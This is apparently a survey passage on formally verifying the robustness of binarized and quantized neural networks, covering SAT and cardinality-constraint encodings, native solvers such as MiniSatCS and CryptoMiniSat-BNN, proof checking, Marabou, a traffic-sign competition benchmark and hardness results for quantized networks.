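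Both explanations are among the six clauses of the direct encoding, the one without auxiliary variables. In general, every explanation a native solver generates is a clause of the direct encoding, so the solver writes out that encoding piece by piece. For n = 100 and k = 50, the full encoding has about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. The method works well as long as the search needs few of them, but in an artificial example from Abío and colleagues, the search ends only after the solver has generated every explanation.

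*From Clauses to Klauses*, by Reeves, Heule and Bryant, adds native cardinality constraints to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver that alternates between a mode suited to finding solutions and a mode suited to proving that none exist. The resulting hybrid propagates the constraints natively in the first mode and uses encoded clauses in the second, because auxiliary variables can make proofs of unsatisfiability much shorter. It cannot take a neuron directly, because the half of the neuron that applies when y is true would become l₁ + … + lₙ + k·¬y ≥ k, which repeats the literal ¬y k times, and the hybrid's constraints may not repeat literals. A hybrid for neurons would be worth trying, since proving robustness means proving unsatisfiability.

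The length of each explanation also matters. Suppose k is 50, y is false, and 60 of a neuron's 100 inputs have become true before the solver detects the conflict. MiniSatCS, an earlier native solver, puts y and all 60 inputs into the conflict clause, for 61 literals. CryptoMiniSat-BNN uses y and only 50 of the inputs, for 51 literals. A clause with m literals excludes one in 2ᵐ assignments, so the shorter clause excludes 1,024 times as many. It also becomes a unit clause sooner in later branches, which lets it force values earlier. The shorter clause is minimal, meaning that it would no longer follow from the neuron if it lost a literal. But there are about 75 billion ways to choose 50 of the 60 inputs, and some choices will suit the rest of the search better than others.

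### MiniSatCS

SAT solvers had native counting before anyone used it on neural networks. In *A Cardinality Solver*, Liffiton and Maglalang observed that a clause is a cardinality constraint with k = 1, and generalized the solver MiniSat accordingly. Their solver, MiniCARD, beat the encodings on every problem made up only of cardinality constraints. On problems that also contained ordinary clauses, the results were mixed.

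Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended MiniSat 2.2 to handle *reified* cardinality constraints, the kind used to encode a neuron. Their system, EEV, combines the resulting solver, MiniSatCS, with a method for training networks that are easy to verify. MiniSatCS writes its constraints as "at most b" instead of the logically equivalent "at least k". It reuses the stored network from one image to the next, which cut the time to build a query by a factor of ten for large networks.

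Jia and Rinard reported a speedup of more than a hundredfold over an unmodified SAT solver. The baselines were MiniSat 2.2 with a sequential counter, the SMT solver Z3, and, in further tests, RoundingSat, a solver for pseudo-Boolean constraints. In a few cases they also tried MiniSat with cardinality networks, which was sometimes faster than the sequential counter and sometimes slower. The comparison with plain MiniSat isolates the effect of the built-in neuron better than most such comparisons, because both solvers share most of their code and ran on the same trained networks. However, Jia and Rinard also changed how MiniSatCS picks the value of a decision variable, which may explain part of the speedup.

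MiniSatCS had the shortest mean solving time on every network, and was between 1.35 and 5,105 times faster than these baselines. Compared with plain MiniSat, it was about 25 to 5,105 times faster. Each comparison used only 40 test images, and some of the times are so short that rounding to a millisecond affects the ratio.

### How much of the speed came from training

EEV makes two changes to how the networks are trained. The first is to how weights are set to zero. Narodytska and colleagues had set a weight to zero when its underlying value was small. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions of an image, this left some layers with far fewer zeros than others. In one digit network, 84% of the weights in the third layer were zero but only 16% in the first. Jia and Rinard gave each weight a separate trainable mask that determines whether the weight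 is zero, so the weight itself determines only the sign. All four layers then had between 83% and 92% zeros, while the total number of zeros stayed nearly the same.

The other change is a penalty on high thresholds. A neuron that is true when at most b of its literals are true becomes false as soon as b + 1 of them are true, so a low b lets the solver infer the output early. A low b also keeps the clause explaining this inference short, at b + 2 literals. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be true or false, a threshold far from n/2 makes the output easier to predict.

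Every row of the table gives the mean solving time with MiniSatCS, so all the differences come from training. CIFAR10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

| Change in training | Network | Before | After | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced zeros | small, digits | 756 s | 0.002 s | 97.6%, 97.4% |
| Balanced zeros | small, CIFAR10 | 0.267 s | 0.003 s | 54.8%, 55.2% |
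| Low thresholds | large, digits | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 98.9%, 96.3% |
| Low thresholds | large, CIFAR10 | 206 s | 0.009 s | 53.9%, 38.8% |

The longest times are underestimates, because the solver stopped after an hour. On the large digit network without low thresholds, it failed to finish 65% of the queries. Balanced zeros alone did not make the large networks practical to verify, but the low thresholds did. With low thresholds, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell considerably, although the large CIFAR10 network became more resistant to attack.

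The speedups from training and from the solver depend on each other, so they cannot simply be multiplied. On the large digit network with low thresholds, switching from the old kind of zero weights to balanced ones made plain MiniSat about 700 times faster, from 174 seconds to 0.24. The same switch made MiniSatCS only seven times faster, since it had needed just 0.034 seconds before. A network that is hard to solve when encoded as clauses can be fairly easy for a solver with native counters, so the special solver offers less of an advantage once training has removed the difficulty.

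The paper reports that EEV solved queries 109 to 15,897 times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks, or 338 to 2,441 times faster including the time to build the query. The real-valued times come from a 2019 paper by Xiao and colleagues, which used mixed-integer programming (linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers) on ReLU networks that were also trained to be easy to verify. The two sets of times therefore come from different kinds of network, training methods, solvers and computers.

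Running plain MiniSat on EEV's trained networks isolates the solver's contribution. The mean solving times below, in seconds, are for networks trained against large changes to the image, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for digits and up to 8/255 for CIFAR10.

| Network | Real-valued, mixed-integer | Binarized, MiniSat | Binarized, MiniSatCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, digits | 2.78 | 0.060 | 0.001 |
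| Large, digits | 37.45 | 0.242 | 0.005 |
| Small, CIFAR10 | 22.33 | 0.070 | 0.001 |
| Large, CIFAR10 | 20.14 | 0.224 | 0.009 |

An ordinary SAT solver working on clauses was about 45 to 320 times faster than the real-valued method, and native constraints added another factor of 25 to 70. The first speedup is larger than the second in the last three of the four rows, and it comes from binarization and training together. Binarization alone would not have been enough. On the large digit network without low thresholds, MiniSatCS reached its one-hour limit on most queries, while the mixed-integer method left about a quarter of its queries unsolved after two minutes.

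The networks also differ in robustness. For changes of up to 2/255 to CIFAR10 images, EEV's best network was provably robust on 32.2% of the test images, and the small real-valued one on 45.9%. At 8/255 EEV did better, with 22.6% against 20.3%. EEV also has an advantage not reflected in these times, because a binarized network involves no rounding errors between its neurons, so the verified property holds on any correct implementation.

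### Clauses, inequalities and native neurons

MiniSatCS produces no proof when it answers unsat, so its users must trust that answer. SAT solvers for ordinary clauses have long recorded their learned clauses so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. Yang and colleagues extended this approach to neurons and compared three forms of the same query.

The clause form went to CaDiCaL. The pseudo-Boolean form, for RoundingSat, takes two inequalities per neuron and no auxiliary variables:

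- l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ k·y
- l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ k − 1 + (n − k + 1)·y

For the example neuron, the inequalities require the three literals to sum to at least 2y and at most 1 + 2y, so the sum is 2 or 3 if y is true and 0 or 1 if y is false. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) uses an equivalent pair for integer programming and attributes much of that method's difficulty to the large coefficients on y, which make the inequalities weak when y may take fractional values. RoundingSat assigns only whole values during its search, so the inequalities propagate as strongly as the counters do. It also combines inequalities by adding them, and reproducing that reasoning with clauses requires long derivations.

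The third form was the neuron built into CryptoMiniSat-BNN, an extension of the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat. The benchmark was the 960 robustness queries from Baluta and colleagues, of which 125 are unsat. Each solver had 500 seconds per query and had to write a proof, which a matching checker verified.

| On 125 unsat queries | CaDiCaL | RoundingSat | CryptoMiniSat-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the neuron | clauses | two inequalities | native |
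| Solved | 77 | 123 | 125 |
| Solved and proof checked | 77 | 67 | 124 |
| Average solving time, unsolved queries counted as 1,000 s | 478 s | 72 s | 16 s |

On the queries that both solvers being compared finished, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 26 times faster than CaDiCaL and 3 times faster than RoundingSat. With proof checking included, it was 9 times faster than CaDiCaL and 18 times faster than RoundingSat. RoundingSat solved nearly all the queries, while CaDiCaL had trouble solving them. RoundingSat then falls behind because its checker, VeriPB, ran out of time on 56 of its 123 proofs, whereas every proof CaDiCaL finished passed the checker in time.

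Judging by the solving times, most of the advantage over clauses does not require code written for neurons. RoundingSat, a general solver, solved 46 more queries than CaDiCaL. The native solver solved two more than RoundingSat and was three times as fast.

RoundingSat probably had only 67 checked proofs because the checker was old. Yang and colleagues used a 2023 version of VeriPB, after finding the 2024 version slightly slower. In *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, Koops (2025) says earlier VeriPB checking sometimes took 1,000 times as long as solving, or longer. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues (2025) have since built faster tools for RoundingSat, and the extended abstract of the same title gives a median checking time of 1.34 times the solving time on their problems. RoundingSat took just under a minute on average for the neural network queries it solved.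 If the new ratio carried over to those queries, most of their proofs would pass well within the limit, and the native solver's advantage with proof checking would shrink towards its advantage without checking. However, the problems are different, so a new run would be needed to confirm this.

### The choice of baseline

The measured value of a native neuron depends heavily on the solver at the other end of the comparison.

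| Native solver | Baseline | Form used by the baseline | Speed-up in solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSatCS | MiniSat | clauses | about 25 to 5,105 |
| MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | inequalities | 1.35 to about 86 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | CaDiCaL | clauses | 26 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | RoundingSat | inequalities | 3 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | MiniSatCS | native | 2 |

MiniSat is a much older and simpler solver than CaDiCaL, which simplifies the formula throughout the search and could recover some of the performance lost to a bulky encoding. That would explain why the hundreds and thousands in the first row do not appear in the third, but the networks also differ. The comparison with CaDiCaL is also flawed, because CryptoMiniSat-BNN is built on a different solver. A cleaner test would give the clauses to CryptoMiniSat itself. The average of 26 also leaves out the 48 queries that CaDiCaL failed to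 solve, where the native solver's advantage was presumably greatest.

Reordering a constraint's literals before encoding it can also improve the clauses. Reeves, Filipe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Literal Sorting on Cardinality Constraint Encodings*, found that a good order speeds up solvers with various encodings. A neuron's inputs have no natural order, so an encoder can choose one. It could, for example, place inputs that tend to be true together next to each other, so that the auxiliary variables stand for partial counts that recur in many conflicts.

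Yang and colleagues compared CryptoMiniSat-BNN with MiniSatCS by running both native solvers without proofs on all 960 queries, sat and unsat. Both solved every query, with CryptoMiniSat-BNN taking at most 75 seconds per query and MiniSatCS up to 309. The factor of two between them cannot be attributed to shorter explanations alone, because CryptoMiniSat also has newer search techniques and stores neurons and clauses in one shared structure. The benchmark is also small enough that one could settle many of its queries by running the network on every allowed input.

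### The price of a checkable answer

A standard SAT proof checker accepts a learned clause if assuming its negation leads to a conflict by unit propagation. This test fails for clauses derived from a native neuron, because the formula contains no clauses that describe the neuron. Yang and colleagues therefore had to extend both proof generation and proof checking. CryptoMiniSat-BNN writes proofs in a new format that includes steps recording that a clause follows from a particular neuron. A second program fills in details that the solver left out. The checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, then verifies every step, so an error in the second program cannot make a false proof pass. The researchers proved the checker correct down to its machine code.

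The new step is simple to check. In the small example above, one step derives "not x₁, or not x₃" from the neuron and the fact that y is false. The checker assumes that x₁ and x₃ are both true and counts the true literals. There are two, which meets the threshold of 2, so y would have to be true, which is a contradiction. If the neuron were encoded as clauses, the checker would have to repeat the propagation through the auxiliary variables.

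Native propagation can work without a new proof format. Reeves, Heule and Bryant kept the standard format by leaving the clauses in the official formula and using the native constraint only to speed up the search. Each explanation then follows from the clauses by unit propagation, provided the encoding propagates fully. The same approach should work for neurons encoded with sequential counters, but the checker would again have to hold the millions of clauses that the native form avoids.

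Producing proofs also restricted the solver. CryptoMiniSat normally replaces a variable with another that always has the same value. Yang and colleagues turned this off for variables in neurons, because justifying the replacement would require a single proof step that combines a neuron with two clauses or a parity constraint, which the format lacks. They also turned off neuron propagation while the solver shortens existing clauses. CryptoMiniSat-BNN beat the other solvers despite these restrictions, so a richer proof format might make it even faster.

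The proof checker exposed a bug in the solver during the benchmark runs, before the experiments were finished. When y is false, fewer than k literals may be true, so at least n − k + 1 of their negations must be true. CryptoMiniSat-BNN uses this second form to keep every constraint in the "at least" form. It then has to watch the negated literals, but the code had failed to update them. As a result, the counters could go wrong, and the solver could infer values that the neuron did not force. In a verifier, such a mistake can lead to a false guarantee of robustness. Ordinary testing would have had trouble finding the bug.

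A checked proof covers only the step from the formula to the answer. If the program that turns the trained network into a formula makes a mistake, the proof will be valid but about the wrong network. The native form helps somewhat, because a formula with one line per neuron is much easier to compare with the network than a few million clauses.

### Certified counting

Native neurons made an even greater difference for counting counterexamples. The approximate counter that Baluta and colleagues used adds random parity constraints and lists the few solutions that remain. Parity constraints are very awkward to write as clauses, but CryptoMiniSat already handled them natively by a form of Gaussian elimination, so Yang and colleagues built on it. Their counter, ApproxMC-BNN, gives the same guarantee as the earlier tool NPAQ.

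To certify a count, the checker needs a list of the solutions and a proof that the list is complete. It cannot certify that the random choices were random. Each query had a limit of 5,000 seconds, and the comparison was with the existing certified counter for clauses.

| On 960 counting queries | Clauses | Native neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, with a certificate written | 663 | 832 |
| Counted and certificate checked | 41 | 827 |

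The counter for clauses finished 69% of the queries, but only 4% passed the check. Its certificate files are enormous because they must give a value for every variable in each solution, including the huge number of auxiliary ones. A native solution lists little more than the neurons' values. On the queries that both methods fully certified, the native one was 218 times faster on average. That average covers at most 41 queries, which are presumably among the easiest.

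Without certificates, the gap between the three forms is much narrower. The native counter, ApproxMC-BNN, counted 868 of the 960 queries, compared with 816 for the best pseudo-Boolean counter and 770 for the best counter for clauses. When it also had to write certificates, the native counter counted 36 fewer queries, which was still more than any of the other counters managed without certificates.

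## Binarized networks with real-valued parts

The encodings in the last two sections require every value inside the network to be a bit. Many binarized networks keep some parts real-valued, most often the input, to recover accuracy. Narodytska and colleagues lost little accuracy when they reduced gray digit images to bits, but *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) reports that binarizing the input drastically lowers accuracy on color photographs of traffic signs. Other networks rescale values between layers or end in an ordinary layer with real weights. Only some of these real-valued parts can be encoded as clauses.

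### Pixels instead of bits

With an unbinarized input, a neuron in the first layer outputs +1 when a signed sum of pixel values reaches a threshold. If the pixels are whole numbers, this condition can still be encoded by counting true bits. Suppose a pixel has the value 24 and may change by one gray level. Its new value is 23 plus the number of true bits among two new bits, which gives 23, 24 or 25. If the pixel's weight is −1, the neuron counts the negations of these bits instead. When each pixel may change by up to ε gray levels, the neuron becomes a reified cardinality constraint with 2ε literals per pixel. This encoding is exact, but it grows quickly with ε. A neuron that covers 27 pixel values has 54 literals for ε = 1 and 810 for ε = 15, and a sequential counter for the larger constraint is roughly 225 times the size of one for the smaller.

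Real-valued inputs have no such finite encoding. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, give a small example with one input x between −1 and 1:

- f₁ = sign(3x + 1)
- f₂ = sign(−4x + 2)
- y = f₁ + f₂

Here f₁ is −1 when x is below −1/3, and f₂ is −1 when x is above 1/2. They are never −1 together, so y is never negative. If an encoder leaves out x and treats f₁ and f₂ as free bits, the formula has a solution with y = −2. An unsat answer is still a valid proof, because the formula allows everything the network can do, but a sat answer may rely on values of f₁ and f₂ that no x produces. To make the formula exact, the encoder has to add the clause "f₁ or f₂", with +1 as true. Finding all such clauses for a whole layer means eliminating the real inputs, which risks the doubly exponential growth of a general eager encoding.

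### When batch normalization disappears

When batch normalization comes directly before a sign function, it folds into the neuron's integer threshold, as in the 2018 encoding. This still works if the network applies max pooling, which takes the largest of several neighboring sums, before normalizing. If the normalization's scale is positive, the largest of four sums reaches the threshold exactly when at least one of them does, so the result is a disjunction of four reified cardinality constraints. A negative scale reverses the inequality and gives a conjunction.

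Normalization *after* a sign function turns −1 and +1 into two other real numbers. If the next layer begins by taking signs again, each result is the original bit, its negation or a constant, and the normalization disappears. If the next layer adds the real numbers directly, it does not. Suppose three bits x₁, x₂ and x₃ become 0.5x₁ + 0.1, 1.3x₂ − 0.2 and 0.9x₃, and the next neuron has weights 1, −1 and 1. Written with literals that count as 1 when true and 0 when false, the neuron outputs +1 when

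5x₁ + 13¬x₂ + 9x₃ ≥ 12.

A false x₂ is enough on its own, but a true x₁ or x₃ is not, so the number of true literals no longer determines the output. This pseudo-Boolean constraint is still exact, and RoundingSat could accept it directly as input. But trained constants have far more digits than these, and n inputs can produce up to 2ⁿ different sums, whereas a plain count has only n + 1 possible values. An encoding that tracks the running total can therefore become very large.

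If the normalized values go into a ReLU or an ordinary output layer, their exact size matters as well as their sign, so the normalization has to stay in the problem as real arithmetic.

### The sign function as a constraint in Marabou

Amir and colleagues kept all the arithmetic by extending the ReLU verifier Marabou, which solves linear constraints with a variant of the simplex method. Marabou treats batch normalization as another linear layer and merges it with the neighboring weighted sum by multiplying the two matrices. Each sign function becomes a constraint f = sign(b) between two real variables.

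The solver keeps a candidate value for every variable. After it has satisfied the linear constraints, it picks a violated sign constraint and sets f to the sign of b. This can violate a linear constraint, which the solver then repairs. If the repairs do not converge, it splits the query into two cases:

- b ≥ 0 and f = 1
- b ≤ −η and f = −1

The method replaces the strict inequality b < 0 with b ≤ −η, where η is a small positive constant. If all of a neuron's inputs are bits, b takes only finitely many values, and a small enough η excludes none of them. With real inputs, b can come arbitrarily close to 0, and neither case covers values between −η and 0. Amir and colleagues therefore state that their method is correct if η is sufficiently small. When one case fails, the solver backtracks and tries the other, without learning a clause from the failure.

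In the example, one split on f₁ is enough. If f₁ is −1, then x is below −1/3, which makes −4x + 2 positive, so f₂ is 1 and y is 0. If f₁ is 1, y cannot be negative.

A split is unnecessary if the bounds l ≤ b ≤ u already fix the sign of b. Otherwise the solver can relax the sign function to four linear inequalities:

- f ≥ −1
- f ≤ 1
- f ≤ 1 − 2b/l
- f ≥ 2b/u − 1

Together they form a trapezoid, the smallest convex region that contains the function's graph. In the example, separate bounds on f₁ and f₂ only show that y is at least −2, while a linear program over the two trapezoids raises that lower bound to −8/9. Since y can only be −2, 0 or 2, it must then be at least 0. The linear program cannot derive this because it treats y as any real number.

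The trapezoid also improves very little as the bounds get tighter. Its area and width are both u − l, so the vertical gap between its upper and lower edges averages 1, half of the range from −1 to 1. Tighter bounds on b leave this average unchanged until l and u are no longer on opposite sides of 0, which fixes the neuron's output. The corresponding region for a ReLU is a triangle whose gap shrinks with the interval.

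Computing bounds this way requires solving two linear programs per neuron, so Marabou does it only once, before the search. During the search it uses a faster but looser method, which bounds each neuron above and below by a single linear expression in the inputs.

To run in parallel, Marabou also divides a query into subqueries, which works best when they are about equally hard. Amir and colleagues therefore split on a neuron whose *polarity*, (u + l)/(u − l), is near 0. A neuron with bounds l = −10 and u = 10 has polarity 0. With bounds −10 and 1, the polarity is about −0.8, and one subquery would probably be much easier than the other. The solver chooses among the five candidates closest to the input, because fixing an early neuron tightens more of the later bounds.

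### Results on two small networks

The first test used a network that classified 90% of digit images correctly. It had four hidden blocks of 50 neurons and two of 10. Amir and colleagues call it strictly binarized, but they left the sign function out of the first block to improve accuracy. As a result, the first neurons with a sign function depend on real-weighted sums of pixels, and the cardinality encoding does not apply to them.

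With 5,000 seconds per query and eight processor cores, Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries. It solved only 218 when it split the input ranges in half instead of using polarity, and 436 when it did not merge linear layers. The two bounding methods were much less useful. Turning off either slightly increased the number of solved queries, although using both gave one more proof. This fits the geometry of the trapezoid, since most of the effort spent on bounds is wasted if they leave the neuron undecided.

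The total of 458 probably makes the task look harder than it was. The images have brightness values from 0 to 1, but half of the queries allowed changes of 1 or more per pixel. If the changes are on the same scale as the brightness values, those queries allow any image, so a picture of a different digit is a counterexample.

The other network was an XNOR-Net, a type of binarized convolutional network. It had two blocks with sign functions, convolutions and max pooling, followed by batch normalization and an ordinary weighted sum. It classified 71% of clothing images correctly. As far as Amir and colleagues knew, nobody had verified a partially binarized network before. With both bounding methods disabled, Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. The 138 proofs took 9 seconds on average, and the 65 counterexamples took about 22 minutes.

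Amir and colleagues left the comparison with SAT-based tools to future work. Their experiments therefore show that a real-valued solver can handle networks that the cardinality encoding cannot, but not how much slower it is than those tools on fully binary networks.

### The traffic-sign benchmark

Postovan and Erașcu contributed a larger benchmark to the yearly verification competition in 2023, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* used it again. The benchmark has three convolutional models that sort German traffic signs into 43 classes.

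| Input image | Binary parameters | Real parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 904,288 | 832 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 pixels | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% |

Only the 30-pixel model has entirely binary parameters, and its input still consists of ordinary color values. The other two models also have real-valued parameters, which come from batch normalization. For each model, the benchmark takes three images and allows every color value to change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. This makes 45 queries, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

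No tool proved any of these properties in either year. The table gives the number of counterexamples found.

| Tool | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 36 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | no result |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 22 |
| Marabou | 18 | not entered |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 |

In 2023 each of the four tools also lost points for one to four wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Rounding may be partly responsible. If one program computes a neuron's sum as slightly above 0 and another computes it as slightly below, the neuron outputs +1 in one program and −1 in the other, and the class scores can differ by whole units. In 2026 the organizers ran each submitted input through a fixed reference program and tolerated output errors of up to 0.0001, which is far smaller than the differences such a flip can cause. No tool lost points on this benchmark that year.

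The absence of proofs may be due to how the networks were trained, and not only to the solvers' relaxation of the sign function. Size alone does not explain it, since α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, proved 127 of 200 properties of two ReLU networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters in the same competition. But the training of those networks included a bounding method, whereas Postovan and Erașcu selected their models for accuracy.

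The counterexamples explain most of the result. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 properties in 2026, so at most nine could hold, and no method can prove a false property. A counterexample for a small change is also one for every larger change to the same image, so any true properties are likely to be among those allowing the smallest changes. Loose relaxation can explain missing proofs only among the nine queries that α,β-CROWN left open, where it is a plausible cause, though some of those properties may be false. A benchmark with more true properties would be a better test, and one could be built by allowing only some pixels to change. Reducing ε below 1 would not help for stored images, because their color values are whole numbers.

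An exact SAT-based method could help settle the open queries, but neither Postovan and Erașcu nor the 2026 competition report describes running a SAT encoding or a native cardinality solver on these models. Postovan and Erașcu note that no tool for the 2018 encoding had been released for testing.

Such a run looks possible for the fully binary model, at least in terms of size. The model applies 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and then 32 filters of 2 × 2, so its parameter count implies 12,544 neurons in the first layer and 23,328 in the second. Each second-layer neuron has 64 binary inputs, so sequential counters would need about 190 million clauses for that layer alone, and could need more than that for each of the 42 comparisons between classes. With native constraints and two bits per color value, the whole query for ε = 1 has fewer than 3 million literals, even before the encoder removes neurons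 whose output cannot change.

Solving it may still be hard because the model has no biases, so every neuron in the second layer has a threshold of exactly 32 out of 64. Jia and Rinard trained their networks to avoid such thresholds. An unsat answer would cover only whole-number color values, while the competition's property also includes the real values in between. Whole numbers are enough for images stored in the usual 8-bit format.

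## Quantized networks as bit-vector formulas

Phones, cars and other small devices mostly run networks with weights of several bits rather than one. Tesla, for example, designed its driver-assistance chip mainly for 8-bit networks (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*). All values in such a network are still whole numbers of fixed width, so a Boolean formula can represent it exactly. But the formula is much larger than for a one-bit network, because each neuron has to multiply its inputs by weights instead of just counting them.

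### Multiply, accumulate, round, clamp

Quantization with F fractional bits replaces a real number a with the whole number nearest to 2^F·a. In an example from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, F is 4, so every number is scaled by 16. A neuron has the weights 9 and −20, which stand for 0.5625 and −1.25, and its inputs are 10 and 2. It computes its output in four steps:

- Multiply: 9 · 10 = 90 and −20 · 2 = −40.
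- Accumulate: 90 − 40 = 50, plus a bias, which is 0 here.
- Round: weights and inputs both carry a factor of 16, so the sum carries it twice. Dividing by 16 gives 3.125, which rounds to 3.
- Clamp: a 6-bit output must lie between 0 and 63, so 3 stays as it is.

The clamp replaces the ReLU. It turns negative values into 0, as a ReLU does, and also caps large ones.

SMT solvers have a theory for this kind of arithmetic, in which each variable is a bit-vector, a fixed-length string of bits. The division by 16 becomes a right shift by four places, and the clamp becomes two nested if-then-else expressions. Because the sum needs more bits than each of its terms, *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives it 2B + log₂ n bits for n products of B-bit numbers, which is 22 bits for 64 inputs of 8 bits each.

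The formula is exact only if it rounds the way the hardware does. Giacobbe and colleagues define rounding as truncation towards zero but encode it as a shift, which rounds down. The two methods agree on positive sums, but −5/2 becomes −2 under truncation and −3 under the shift. The difference can remain after clamping because they add the bias after rounding.

### Bit-blasting three times x

Let x be a 4-bit input with bits x₃x₂x₁x₀. Since 2x is x shifted left by one place, a single addition, x + 2x, computes the six-bit product p = 3x.

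| Output bit | Definition | Carry to the next bit | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | x₀ | none | 0 |
| p₁ | x₁ xor x₀ | c₁: both x₁ and x₀ | 7 |
| p₂ | x₂ xor x₁ xor c₁ | c₂: at least two of x₂, x₁, c₁ | 14 |
| p₃ | x₃ xor x₂ xor c₂ | c₃: at least two of x₃, x₂, c₂ | 14 |
| p₄ | x₃ xor c₃ | p₅: both x₃ and c₃ | 7 |

That makes 42 clauses and eight new variables. A full adder takes 14 clauses, eight for the sum bit and six for the carry.

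This gives a rough estimate for a whole layer. About half the bits of a typical B-bit weight are 1, so multiplying by it takes B/2 − 1 additions of about B bits each. Adding the product to the neuron's total takes another 2B + log₂ n steps. At 14 clauses per step, each weight costs about

14 · (B²/2 + B + log₂ n) clauses.

| Layer | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 inputs, 64 neurons | 1.0 million | 2.6 million | 8.6 million |
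| 256 inputs, 256 neurons | 18 million | 44 million | 140 million |

The count grows slightly faster than the square of the layer width, and its growth with bit width approaches quadratic. Formulas can be much smaller in practice because solvers simplify them and because small pixel changes leave many input bits constant, as with binarized networks.

Unit propagation also works poorly on adders. If x is at most 5, then 3x is at most 15, which fits in four bits, so p₄ and p₅ must be 0. The clauses for "x is at most 5" make x₃ false and prevent x₂ and x₁ from both being true. Unit propagation derives p₅ = 0 from these clauses but not p₄ = 0. Deriving p₄ = 0 requires a case split on x₂, or a guess that p₄ is 1 followed by a conflict. Treating x as a number instead of four bits gives the bound on 3x with one multiplication.

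### Why the real-valued verdict is not enough

One could avoid these circuits by verifying the network over the real numbers and assuming that the result carries over. Giacobbe and colleagues show that it need not. Part of their example network halves its input, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by 3/2, truncating after each multiplication. For the input 3/2, the steps are:

| Fractional bits | Half the input | 1 minus that | Output |
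|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Real numbers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The output falls and then rises as precision increases. If the boundary between two classes lies between 1/4 and 3/8, the network with two fractional bits chooses a different class from all the others. Giacobbe and colleagues use this to construct one query in which only the middle precision is vulnerable and another in which only it is robust. Checking a more precise version of a network therefore doesn't establish whether a less precise one is robust.

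They also measured how often quantization changes whether an image is robust, using an 890-neuron network trained on handwritten digits, at precisions from 6 to 10 bits. Every method gave an answer for 244 of the 300 test images. At 6 bits, 25.0% of these 244 images were robust only for the real-valued network, and 3.3% only for the quantized one. At 10 bits, each figure was 0.4%, or one image.

However, the 25% makes the danger look greater than it is. The 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the unperturbed images, and its robust accuracy was only 3.7 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy. Most of the mismatches therefore come from lost accuracy, which an ordinary test would reveal. The few mismatches at higher precision are harder to detect. Real-valued attacks were also unreliable, and at 10 bits a fifth of them failed on the quantized network.

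Changing a network's numerical precision can change how far its predictions differ between similar inputs, even when its accuracy hardly changes. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict mathematics scores out of 100. They used a formula containing two copies of the network to find how far the predictions could differ for two students identical in everything but gender. The largest possible difference was 22 points at 6 bits and 15 at 10 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 in all versions.

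Adding bits to a quantized network can make it less robust, but usually does not. Zhang and colleagues found that in networks trained with quantization-aware training, robustness improved greatly with more bits, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Boolector, an SMT solver specialized in bit-vectors, took a median of 3 hours and 25 minutes to answer a query exactly on the 6-bit digit network when the formula added each neuron's products sequentially. Giacobbe and colleagues then arranged the additions as a balanced tree, which leaves the sum unchanged but reduces the longest chain of additions for n products from n − 1 to about log₂ n. The median fell to 18 minutes. From 7 bits upwards, the sequential version never finished within 16 hours, while the balanced version had medians from 1 hour 29 minutes at 7 bits to almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Three other SMT solvers, Z3, CVC4 and Yices2,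 failed on the 6-bit network with either arrangement.

### What the hardness result assumes

Henzinger and colleagues asked whether quantized networks are slow to verify because the tools are immature or because the problem is harder than for real-valued networks. They proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete, and computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP does.

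The proof translates Boolean formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks. If a formula has k variables under "for all", the other variables may need a different value for each of the 2^k combinations of those variables' values. In Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić's technical report of the same title (2020), the full proof stores all these values in single neurons that are 2^k bits wide. For k = 20, each neuron has about a million bits. The description of the network stays short because the number 2^k takes only k + 1 binary digits to write. The output condition applies logical operations to all the bits of these neurons at once.

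*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete, whether the conditions on its inputs and outputs are linear inequalities or bit-level formulas. The problem is in NP because a counterexample is no longer than the network's description and can be checked by running the network. It becomes PSPACE-hard only when the bit width is a separate input written in binary and the conditions are bit-level formulas. With linear inequalities, it stays NP-complete even when the bit width is given in this way.

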